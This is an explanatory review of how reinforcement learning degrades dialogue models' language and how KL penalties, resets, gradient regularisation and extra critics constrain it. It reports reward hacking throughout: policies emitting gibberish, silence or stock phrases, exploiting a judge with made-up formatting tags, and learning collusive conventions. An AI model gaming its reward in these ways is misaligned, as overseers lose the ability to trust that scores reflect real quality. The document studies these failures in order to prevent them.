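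A fixed decoder is only safe with codes like those it was trained on. In one variant, the decoder trained on codes from a separate network that had seen the human reply, which isn't available when the model is in use. Even before reinforcement learning, that mismatch left perplexity at 80 or more in the negotiation game, compared with about 5 without the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues also tried codes made of continuous numbers instead of symbols, and reinforcement learning on these was unstable. They suspected that the policy was reaching codes that supervised training had never covered, which would be the same problem that critics have with unfamiliar text.

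### Random tokens, silence and stray commands

Language can break down without raising the reward. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a text version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, each surviving player speaks twice, using up to 20 tokens each time, and the group votes on whom to eject. The policy was RWKV, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

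The basic reward came from winning and from completing tasks. In the full version, crewmates also earned a reward for messages that changed the others' minds in the right direction:

$$r_t=B_t-B_{t'}$$

$B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter after the message, and $B_{t'}$ is the same sum before it. These crewmates therefore acted as the critic. A KL penalty was meant to keep the policy close to the original RWKV.

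When Sarkar and colleagues set the weight of this penalty too low, every model they trained with reinforcement learning drifted away from natural language within a few iterations. The models produced random tokens in discussions, and their performance stopped improving. The garbled replies on MultiWOZ earned a high reward, but these seem only to have done harm. Sarkar and colleagues described the failure but did not report the weight or measure the drift.

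A second failure did help the crewmates win. When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes learned to stay silent by printing only a line break. The imposter was then the only player to speak, and everyone voted against the speaker. Crewmates also learned to wait in the starting room, where they could witness a murder or vote out anyone who left. Crewmates using these conventions won nearly every game in the first round of training, but they would lose to an imposter who knew about the conventions. Sarkar and colleagues fixed the problem by freezing one crewmate so that it could not join the convention. Lewis and colleagues had frozen a player for much the same reason.

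In the third failure, the model produced game commands during discussions. It uses special tokens for game actions such as moving or waiting, and reinforcement learning made these tokens more likely in every context. Also training the model to predict the player's next observation preserved enough of its ordinary language to prevent this.

With these fixes, the full method won about twice as often as reinforcement learning on the game's own reward, but the language was still poor in places. In one printed discussion, the player Yellow says that it is Orange and that Orange has killed Red, although Red is alive and speaks two turns later.

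### Later and larger models

Sarkar and colleagues used a small model by 2025 standards. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had already replayed the game of books, hats and balls with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Their main experiments used no human games and no KL penalty. In each of ten rounds, the latest version of the model played 500 games against itself, and they fine-tuned it on the conversations with above-average scores.

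The model's conversations got shorter and its vocabulary shrank, but its language did not collapse. The share of its messages that were false, impossible or contradictory fell from 27% to 6%. Its average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. It closed deals with people in 76.5% of games, up from 13.3%.

Liao and colleagues also ran a cooperative version in which both players received the sum of their points, and there the conversations grew longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded. They suggested that sharing information helps players score in the cooperative game, whereas long arguments in the original game often end without a deal, so the filter removes them. If so, the incentive to be brief comes from the task rather than from a fault in a critic.

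The paper suggests that language may not have collapsed because ten rounds were too few for the model to overfit to itself, or because better language models resist the problem. The training method may also explain this, because it copies good conversations and never pushes down the probability of bad ones. GPT-3.5 also had easy gains available, since it had reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8% of games before training. Most of the improvement came from following the rules and closing deals, not from better bargaining.

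More recent models still learn habits that suit one simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains customer-service agents to make the right changes to a database. The reward depends on the database, so the agent's wording affects the reward only by influencing the simulated user. One test compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in training for both, but it gave one version predictable replies and the other more varied ones.

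The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then dropped sharply, which did not happen with the original simulator. The agent trained with the varied user held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually outscored the other agent. According to the paper, agents learn phrasings that draw hints or favourable answers from a particular simulator. The experiment did not measure language quality, so it shows overfitting to the simulator but not degeneration.

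Adding a learned reward model does not necessarily help. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), policies trained with one still picked up habits such as asking several questions in one reply.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained models with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters to act as sellers in contract negotiations with frozen OpenAI models. They measured both the sellers' habits and their results. The reward was the value of the deal to the seller, minus small penalties for badly formatted turns and long negotiations. All runs had the same KL penalty, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, varied.

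At ten times the standard learning rate, the 2.3-billion-parameter seller began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate". Each turn was supposed to contain a few sentences for the buyer, followed by a machine-readable command. In 91.6% of turns, part of the command appeared in the sentences, much like the stray commands in *Among Us*. The seller's average score still rose by 0.05 on a scale from −0.3 to 1, but the gain came mainly against a newer OpenAI buyer from the same family as the training buyers, not against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

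The 31-billion-parameter seller's language broke down less severely. At three times the standard rate, it opened 30.3% of its turns with the same three words, about twice the share at the standard rate, though it performed equally well at both rates. Yet it had moved further from its starting model than the small seller with the leaking commands (a KL divergence of 0.437 against 0.313), so this distance was a poor guide to which seller had the worse language. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

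### Who has to understand the words

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer a useful comparison. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that a reward for correct final answers sets no upper limit on how far those steps can drift from human language. The reward depends only on the probability of the right answer, so the steps can change in any way that doesn't lower that probability. Supervised training does set a limit, because the model must also predict the human-readable steps.

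The proof shows only that language can drift. Sullivan and Koller trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics and asked other models to guess the answers from parts of the written steps. For Llama and Gemma, the steps were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, which fits their hypothesis that language drifts when a model learns something new.

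Conversation usually constrains a model's language more than private reasoning does, because the words have to affect a partner. How well this works depends on the partner. A frozen simulator trained on human data will mostly respond to ordinary language, though it may also respond to nagging. A partner that learns alongside the policy can adapt to silence or a private code. On MultiWOZ, the policy had no partner, because the user's turns were recorded and didn't change in response to its replies. The replies became least readable there, while still earning a high reward.

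### What differed between the experiments

| Experiment | Model | Protection for language | Language after training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, hats and balls, 2017 | Small recurrent network | Frozen partner, supervised updates | Readable, with repeated demands | Simulator and people |
| The same game, 2019 | Small recurrent network | Frozen partner, supervised updates | Five distinct replies | Simulator |
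| MultiWOZ, 2019 | Small recurrent network | None | Unreadable | Script |
| The same game, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | None | Readable, with a smaller vocabulary | Self-play and people |
| *Among Us*, 2025 | 1.5 billion parameters | KL penalty, too weak | Random tokens | Games between models |
| Contract negotiation, 2026 | 2.3 billion parameters, highest learning rate | KL penalty | Stock openings, leaked commands | Two unfamiliar models |

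The unreadable text came from models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, trained with weak protection or none. This doesn't show that larger models are safe, because GPT-3.5 also had a gentler training method and only ten rounds. The contract negotiations are the closest to a fair comparison of sizes, because every seller had the same penalty. In those negotiations, even the largest model became more formulaic at the higher learning rate.

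The effect of protection is clearer, because two of the experiments varied it while keeping the model and task the same. Occasional supervised updates made the MultiWOZ replies readable, and a stronger KL penalty kept the *Among Us* players speaking English. These results don't show that protection prevents canned replies, since the 2019 negotiator was down to five replies despite a supervised update after every four reinforcement updates.

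Only the 2017 and 2024 experiments tested their policies on people. Reinforcement learning lowered the 2017 model's score against people and raised the 2024 model's about sixfold, from a starting score near zero. Both models closed fewer deals with people than with their simulated partners, 67.3% against 89.9% in 2017 and 76.5% against 96.4% in 2024. The success rates from the other experiments may also be higher than they would be with people. Testing with a simulator from a different model family, as in the two 2026 studies, reveals some of this gap and costs less than hiring people.

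## How does a fluency constraint work, and how strong must it be?

A fluency constraint keeps a policy's replies close to ordinary human language while training raises its reward. The supervised updates and the fixed decoder in the previous section are two examples. For large language models, the most common constraint is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward for text that the model would rarely have written before reinforcement learning. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength, and in simple cases a short calculation gives its exact effect.

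### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the critic's score for a reply $y$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every reply the same probability. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

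Training estimates the divergence from the replies the policy samples. In the usual arrangement, which Bista describes, the critic's score arrives at the end of the reply, while each token carries its own deduction of about

$$\beta\left(\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. Suppose the policy gives "tom" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and the reference model gives it 0.005. The logarithm of that hundredfold difference is 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the word costs 0.46. A word that both models find equally likely costs nothing.

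To find the policy that maximises $J$, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

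*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives this proof for image generators, but the proof holds for any model that assigns probabilities. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Under $\pi^*$, each reply's probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

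Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 can therefore be a strong constraint with one critic and a weak one with a critic whose scores span a wider range.

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model's probability is the prior, or how plausible the reply was before the critic scored it. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the critic, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Suppose β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The evidence is then that probability, and the best policy writes what the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

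On this reading, choosing β means deciding how far to trust the critic. If β is large, the critic's score counts as weak evidence and the prior stays nearly unchanged. The score has more influence as β gets smaller, until it can override almost anything the reference model learned from human text.

Without the penalty there is no prior, so the best policy produces only the highest-scoring replies, as in the earlier four-reply example. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that neither a perfect reward nor a search through every possible text would prevent this. They saw reasons to keep the whole distribution even in translation or summarisation, where a user may want only the single best output, because the distribution shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most likely output is often poor.

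They went further and credited the method's success to the KL term rather than reward maximisation. Their evidence was that reinforcement learning without the term degenerates, while methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward get comparable results. They also distinguished choosing the wrong target, through a bad critic or a bad β, from failing to reach the target during training. They acknowledged that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

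### How abruptly a weak penalty fails

The formula gives exact answers for the four replies to "Do you have any pets?". Reply A, the correct answer about Tom the cat, had a starting probability of 30% and a score of 0.6. Reply B, a contradiction, started at 50% and scored −0.8. Reply C, "What about you?", started at 19.9% and scored 0. Reply D, "cat tom cat my cat tom", started at 0.1% and scored 0.95.

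| β | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 20.3% | 0.1% | −0.18 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 56.2% | 23.1% | 20.5% | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.63 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 21.5% | 0% | 0% | 78.5% | 0.87 | 5.16 |

At β = 10 the policy has barely learned anything and still contradicts its persona almost half the time. At β = 0.2 it nearly always gives the right answer. At β = 0.05 it has the highest average score in the table but mostly writes nonsense.

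The last three rows match rounds 5, 10 and 20 of the earlier training table. The simplified rule used for that table multiplied each probability by $e^{r}$ each round, so $n$ rounds give the same result as a penalty with β = 1/$n$. The penalty therefore works like stopping early, except that the policy stays at the stopping point however long training continues.

The failure is sudden because β sits in the exponent of the odds. The reference model is 300 times as likely to write A as D, but D's score is 0.35 higher, which multiplies its odds by $e^{0.35/\beta}$. This factor is 1.4 at β = 1 and 33 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.05 it is about 1,100, which exceeds 300. The two replies are equally likely near β = 0.061, and cutting β from 0.1 to 0.044 raises D's probability from 10% to 90%.

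For any good reply A and overrated reply D, the tie comes at

$$\beta=\frac{r(D)-r(A)}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D)}$$

The penalty must be stronger if the critic overrates D by more, or if the reference model gives D a higher probability. Suppose the critic had overrated C instead, scoring "What about you?" at 0.95. C starts at 19.9%, so it would tie with A at β ≈ 0.85, about 14 times the threshold for D. A KL penalty is therefore far better at keeping out gibberish, which has a very low probability under a language model, than at keeping out canned English. Nobody can use the formula to set β in advance, though, because the critic's worst overestimates are usually for replies that nobody has seen yet.

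A similar constraint is possible without training if the reference model writes $N$ replies and the critic picks the best. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* gives an upper limit of $\log N-(N-1)/N$ on how far this moves the output from the reference model, or about 1.8 nats for 16 replies. In the example, the best of 16 replies would be A 98% of the time and D 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 replies, it would be D 63% of the time. The drawback is that the model has to write all $N$ replies every time someone uses it.

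### Variety under the penalty

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and adds that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the best policy does too and therefore cannot collapse. This is true only in the narrow sense that no option's probability reaches zero. At β = 0.05, reply B in the example has a probability of about one in four trillion.

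GX-Chen et al. (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*: the penalised objective itself reduces variety, whatever algorithm optimises it. They described two common situations in which this happens. When the penalty is weak, it magnifies small differences in score. When answers all earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change, so an answer that the reference model wrote a hundred times as often as another keeps that advantage. They rescaled the rewards to give every kind of high-scoring answer a substantial probability, and this improved diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical compounds.

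*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward. The KL penalty only counteracts that goal, and it needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which leads the policy to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This would help against canned replies when the critic is sound, but not against D, which scores higher than A.

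### Chatbots that learned from their users' reactions

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tested the penalty with people in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website, recorded 14,232 exchanges (each a user's message and a bot's reply), and used these to compute rewards. A reply got a higher reward if the user responded cheerfully, moved from a negative to a positive mood, typed more, stayed longer or laughed (measured by counting each "ha"). It also got a higher reward if it asked a question or was similar in meaning to the user's message.

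They then trained new bots on this fixed set of exchanges. Each bot was a recurrent network with a 20,000-token vocabulary. The bots were trained with Q-learning, in which a network predicts the future reward of every possible next word and the bot favours words with high predicted reward. The penalised versions maximised the reward divided by a constant (equivalent to β) minus the KL divergence from the original dialogue model.

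Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit. Greeted with "hey, what's up?", it asked "where did you get??", said it sounded exciting, and ran on until it was cut off mid-sentence. The question reward depended only on the bot's own words, so the bot could get it whatever the user did. The bots trained with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences and became noticeably polite and cheerful.

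Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the bots and gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales. For fluency, they rated the unpenalised bot 2.36 and the three penalised versions 3.24, 3.73 and 3.47. For overall quality, they rated the unpenalised bot 1.87 and the penalised versions 2.38, 2.33 and 2.60. The margins of error on quality overlapped, but the penalised bots' total ratings were significantly higher.

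Jaques and colleagues also trained a penalised bot solely to ask questions. It got the highest fluency rating in the study, 4.31, so the question reward did no visible damage with the penalty in place. They also tried a different constraint, which drew candidate words from the original model and let the value function choose among them. This bot's fluency was only 1.87, worse than with no constraint. The value function had learned unrealistic estimates for ordinary language, so it picked odd words from the candidates. Limiting the choice to words the original model might produce is therefore not enough if the choice ignores how likely they are.

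The penalty protected the bots' language from the rewards but did not improve the rewards themselves. Users reacted better to the penalised bots than to the original model, but did not rate their quality higher. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the rewards did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 45,179 exchanges and 80 new raters. This time they kept only the rewards that were higher for replies users had voted up, which excluded conversation length. The table gives the ratings from both studies. "Soft" Q-learning relies less on the single highest prediction, and the averaged reference combines several dialogue models.

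| Bot | Quality 2019 | Fluency 2019 | Diversity 2019 | Quality 2020 | Fluency 2020 | Diversity 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 |
| KL penalty, soft Q-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 |
| KL penalty, soft Q-learning, averaged reference | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
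| Original model | not reported | not reported | not reported | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 |

In 2020 the penalty's fluency advantage had almost disappeared. The penalty now mainly affected diversity, where the unpenalised bot scored 1.15, close to the lowest possible rating. The original model was rated best on all three measures, by the widest margin on diversity, and even the penalised bots repeated themselves more than it did. Jaques and colleagues thought that, with so little data, the bots had narrowed their output to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

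A reward aimed at the problem did better. One penalised bot, trained only to avoid repeating itself, got the highest total rating of any bot trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 15.48 against 16.03 for the original model, a difference well within the margin of error. Across two studies and several rewards, the best result on rated quality was roughly equal to the original model's. These were small recurrent networks, so the result is weak evidence of how much a modern model can gain. But the penalty failed to stop a loss of variety, as the formula predicts.

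### A teacher who says nothing

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy can stay close to its reference model in KL divergence and still behave in ways that almost no person would. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. Mixtral was also the teacher's reference model. After each student turn, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

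They first tried the ordinary penalty but could not find a β that worked. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never began to learn. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained versions with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more turns, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence every time, but it used most of the budget to make silence more likely. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat policy's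 in 89% of cases and over the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

The budgets allow large changes in the policy, even though they sound tight. A policy that always gives the same reply is $\log(1/q)$ nats away from the reference model, where $q$ is the reply's probability under the reference model. In the four-reply example, a policy that writes "cat tom cat my cat tom" every time is only 6.9 nats away. A budget of ten nats would let a policy always give a reply that the reference model gives once in 22,000 conversations.

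Most of the KL divergence also came from the first few empty replies, because Mixtral gave them low probability. After those, Mixtral gave further empty replies high probability, so they added very little. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the KL limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat policy and rose for the 20-nat one. They concluded that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. Some training code uses the average, as in *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a language model for research on catalysts. Averaged over 256 tokens, 20 nats is less than 0.08 per token, which looks harmless.

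Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they were right, the policy was further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them. A model that imitates people has to assign some probability to things they would never do, because its data can't rule those things out, and simple patterns are especially hard to rule out. Reinforcement learning can find these behaviors and make them more likely.

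They proved a version of this for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. When something unprecedented happens, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the predictor stays below a limit that depends on how short a description of the reward and the event can be. More human data doesn't tighten this limit for a given event, because "people behave normally until this event and then pursue the reward" fits all the data so far and needs only a slightly longer program than "people behave normally".

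No real model is such a predictor, and the experiment covered one task with a handful of training runs. The critic's flaw was also easy to exploit by staying silent, since it rewarded the teacher for the student's mood, which doesn't measure teaching. Still, once silence, loops or stock phrases have begun, more of the same is plausible to a language model. One proposed alternative is a more cautious reference model that withholds probability wherever its data leave doubt and asks a person for help, but nobody yet knows how to build one efficiently.

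### When the penalty holds the policy back

A strong penalty can prevent degradation but also limit improvement. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes training a model to prove theorems, during which the model became less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Raising the KL weight to 0.1 preserved the model's variety and stopped this decline, but the trained model was not substantially better than the one it started from. In experiments on mathematics problems, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) likewise found that performance fell as the KL weight, β, rose.

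Periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy loosens the constraint. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves within each stage of training but lets it move further overall. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines a KL penalty with such resets to keep long training runs stable.

In theory, resets weaken the penalty. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so $i$ stages with a penalty of β lead to the same optimum as one stage with β/$i$. In the four-reply example, β = 0.2 gives a good policy after one stage, but after four stages it gives the policy for β = 0.05, which produces nonsense 79% of the time.

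Resets have worked better in experiments than this suggests. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise online posts and used a separate reward model to compare the summaries with human ones. A model of one billion parameters won 62.2% of the comparisons with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% with resets, a rate that no fixed β matched. Three of the four models they tested improved with resets, and the fourth stayed about the same. They argued that resets helped because the long stages of training between them steered the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward.

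### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

That explanation led Ackermann and colleagues to a constraint that does not use a reference model at all. They argued that the critic's errors often form narrow peaks, where a slight change in the policy loses much of the reward, whereas real quality changes more gradually. Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore steers training towards flat regions:

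$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

$J(\theta)$ is the expected reward for a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term, the squared length of the reward's gradient, which is large where the reward changes steeply. To apply this term, training computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one setup, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds the policy took to generate its replies.

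A test of gradient regularisation used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for assistants, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared each answer with a reference answer. A three-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of comparisons before reinforcement learning. It won 44.2% after training with no constraint, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. For two smaller models, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by less than two percentage points.

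A second test used school mathematics. One group of models received its reward from a rule that checked the answer and its format. For the other group, a small language model that could see the true answer replaced the rule's check for correctness. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model actually got right.

| Constraint | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
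|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty was useless or harmful when the rule supplied the reward, but when the judge did, it kept the larger model from losing nearly all its mathematical ability. Without a constraint, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags.

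Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns, but the mathematical argument for it assumes continuous actions, and words are discrete. The largest model tested had three billion parameters, and the experiments did not measure fluency or variety directly. Ackermann and colleagues warned that the method could favour a flat region where the critic is wrong. They saw no case of this, but a stock reply that a critic overrates in any wording and after any message might be an example.

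### Whether current training still uses the penalty

In 2025 and 2026 developers disagreed about whether to keep the penalty, partly because they used different kinds of reward. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it when training with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. The case for dropping it is that it slows learning, and that a rule that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a trained critic.

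The penalty remains standard when the reward comes from a trained reward model. Bista (August 2026) includes it in the usual recipe as protection against the reward model's errors. *CatalyticMLLM* keeps it explicitly to prevent "language degradation" and drift in answer format.

At least one large study of chat training with language-model judges used no KL penalty by default. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models of four to eight billion parameters at Meta on general instructions, and left the penalty out because they had not seen it improve performance.

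The training method may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that samples several replies to each prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the standard deviation. As the scores get closer together, this division magnifies the remaining differences, so a fixed β restrains the policy less. The finding covers only the penalties they tried, and a much heavier penalty might have prevented reward hacking or just stopped the policy from learning.

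*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) also reports no noticeable effect from the penalty when training on tasks that take many turns. But it compared success rates, not the quality of the language. The MultiWOZ experiment showed that success can rise while replies become unreadable, so this result is no evidence that fluency is safe without a penalty. The *Among Us* players did drift into random tokens when the KL weight was too low, though they came from a smaller and weaker model.

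Some developers use a KL term for a different purpose, to keep training stable. In small experiments with models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without one when the reward was rare and came only at the end. That term measured the distance from a recent copy of the policy, since there was no earlier model to use as a reference. It limits how fast the policy changes but does not tie the policy to human language.

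Even with a fixed reference model, the results depend on how the KL divergence is estimated and how the estimate is used in training. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares several combinations, using estimators that include the simple difference of log probabilities given above and a variant that is never negative. Subtracting the simple estimate from the reward worked best. Subtracting the variant from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested, but adding it to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, gave stable training. When the policy learned from replies written by slightly older versions of itself, as often happens in large training runs, training was unstable without the penalty and with two of the four ways of including it.

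## Why use several critics, and how well do they work together?

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference model, but it adds no information about which replies are good. Developers can also reward fluency directly by adding a critic that scores it. One reason to do so is that a single critic usually scores only one quality. Song and colleagues give the example of a speaker whose persona includes owning a Honda Civic. When someone complains about the price of parking, the model replies, "Well, I don't have a car. Bike instead lol." This is natural English but contradicts the persona. "Cat tom cat my cat tom", from the earlier four-reply example, fits its persona but isn't natural English.

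Li and colleagues planned for this problem in 2016. They rewarded replies that were easy to answer and that added something new, but they expected some ungrammatical or incoherent replies to score well on both counts. They therefore added a coherence reward with two parts. The first was the probability of the reply given the conversation, according to a supervised model. The second was the probability of the user's message given the reply, according to a model trained in reverse. "I don't know" scores poorly on the second part because it could follow almost any message. Coherence received half of the weight, and the other two rewards received a quarter each.

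### Training two critics in different ways

Song and colleagues used the consistency critic described in the first section and a naturalness critic, a small recurrent network that estimates the probability that a human wrote the reply. They first gave the policy supervised training on film subtitles and persona conversations. They then trained the naturalness critic to tell human replies from the policy's. Training then repeated three steps:

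1. The policy samples replies, both critics score them, and the policy gradient updates the policy.
2. The policy takes some supervised steps on human replies.
3. The updated policy writes new replies, and the naturalness critic trains on these and on human ones.

The consistency critic stayed frozen throughout because only a person could label whether a new reply contradicts the persona. The naturalness critic's labels need no human annotator, since every human reply counts as natural and every policy reply as unnatural.

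Retraining makes the naturalness critic harder to exploit. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of human and policy replies and becomes as accurate as possible. By Bayes' rule, its score for a reply $y$ is then

$$\frac{h(y)}{h(y)+\pi(y)}$$

where $h(y)$ is the reply's frequency among human replies and $\pi(y)$ is its frequency among the policy's. If people and the policy both write "What about you?" once in a thousand replies, it scores 0.5. If the policy starts writing it half the time, the score drops to 0.002. Retraining therefore works against canned replies, which a KL penalty handles badly.

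A real critic is less accurate than this, always lags a little behind the policy, and has to keep training. ATT, the metric that BlenderBot exploited with exclamation marks, was developed through a similar cycle of attack and retraining, but it was frozen by the time BlenderBot trained against it.

The naturalness critic read only the reply. Song and colleagues tried including the user's message, but this did not make the critic much more accurate. As a result, neither critic checked whether a reply answered the message, and only the supervised steps taught the policy to answer it.

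The reward combined the two scores:

$$R=\lambda R_1+(1-\lambda)R_2,\qquad \lambda=0.4$$

$R_1$ is the naturalness score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.4. $R_2$ is the consistency score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and has a weight of 0.6. Because consistency has twice the range as well as a larger weight, going from its worst to its best score adds 1.2 to the reward, compared with 0.4 for naturalness.

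Even with two critics, training was unstable when the policy learned only from the policy gradient, so Song and colleagues kept the supervised steps, which also constrain the policy to write fluently.

### What each critic contributed

To measure the effect of each critic, Song and colleagues trained versions of the policy with one critic, both or neither. The two consistency critics were a small recurrent network (81% accurate on test pairs) and a version of the language model BERT (89%).

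| Critics used | Perplexity | Diversity | Contradictions | Replies that follow from the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 823 | 12.08% | 13.23% |
| Naturalness only | 32.3 | 1078 | 11.32% | 14.01% |
| Consistency only (small network) | 40.9 | 639 | 7.52% | 16.98% |
| Consistency only (BERT) | 41.3 | 517 | 7.19% | 17.13% |
| Naturalness and consistency (small network) | 30.2 | 1289 | 5.93% | 18.71% |
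| Naturalness and consistency (BERT) | 29.9 | 1275 | 5.56% | 19.07% |

Diversity is measured as distinct-2, in ten-thousandths, so 1275 means 0.1275. A separate classifier counted the contradictions because the training critic's scores would have been biased towards the policy trained against it.

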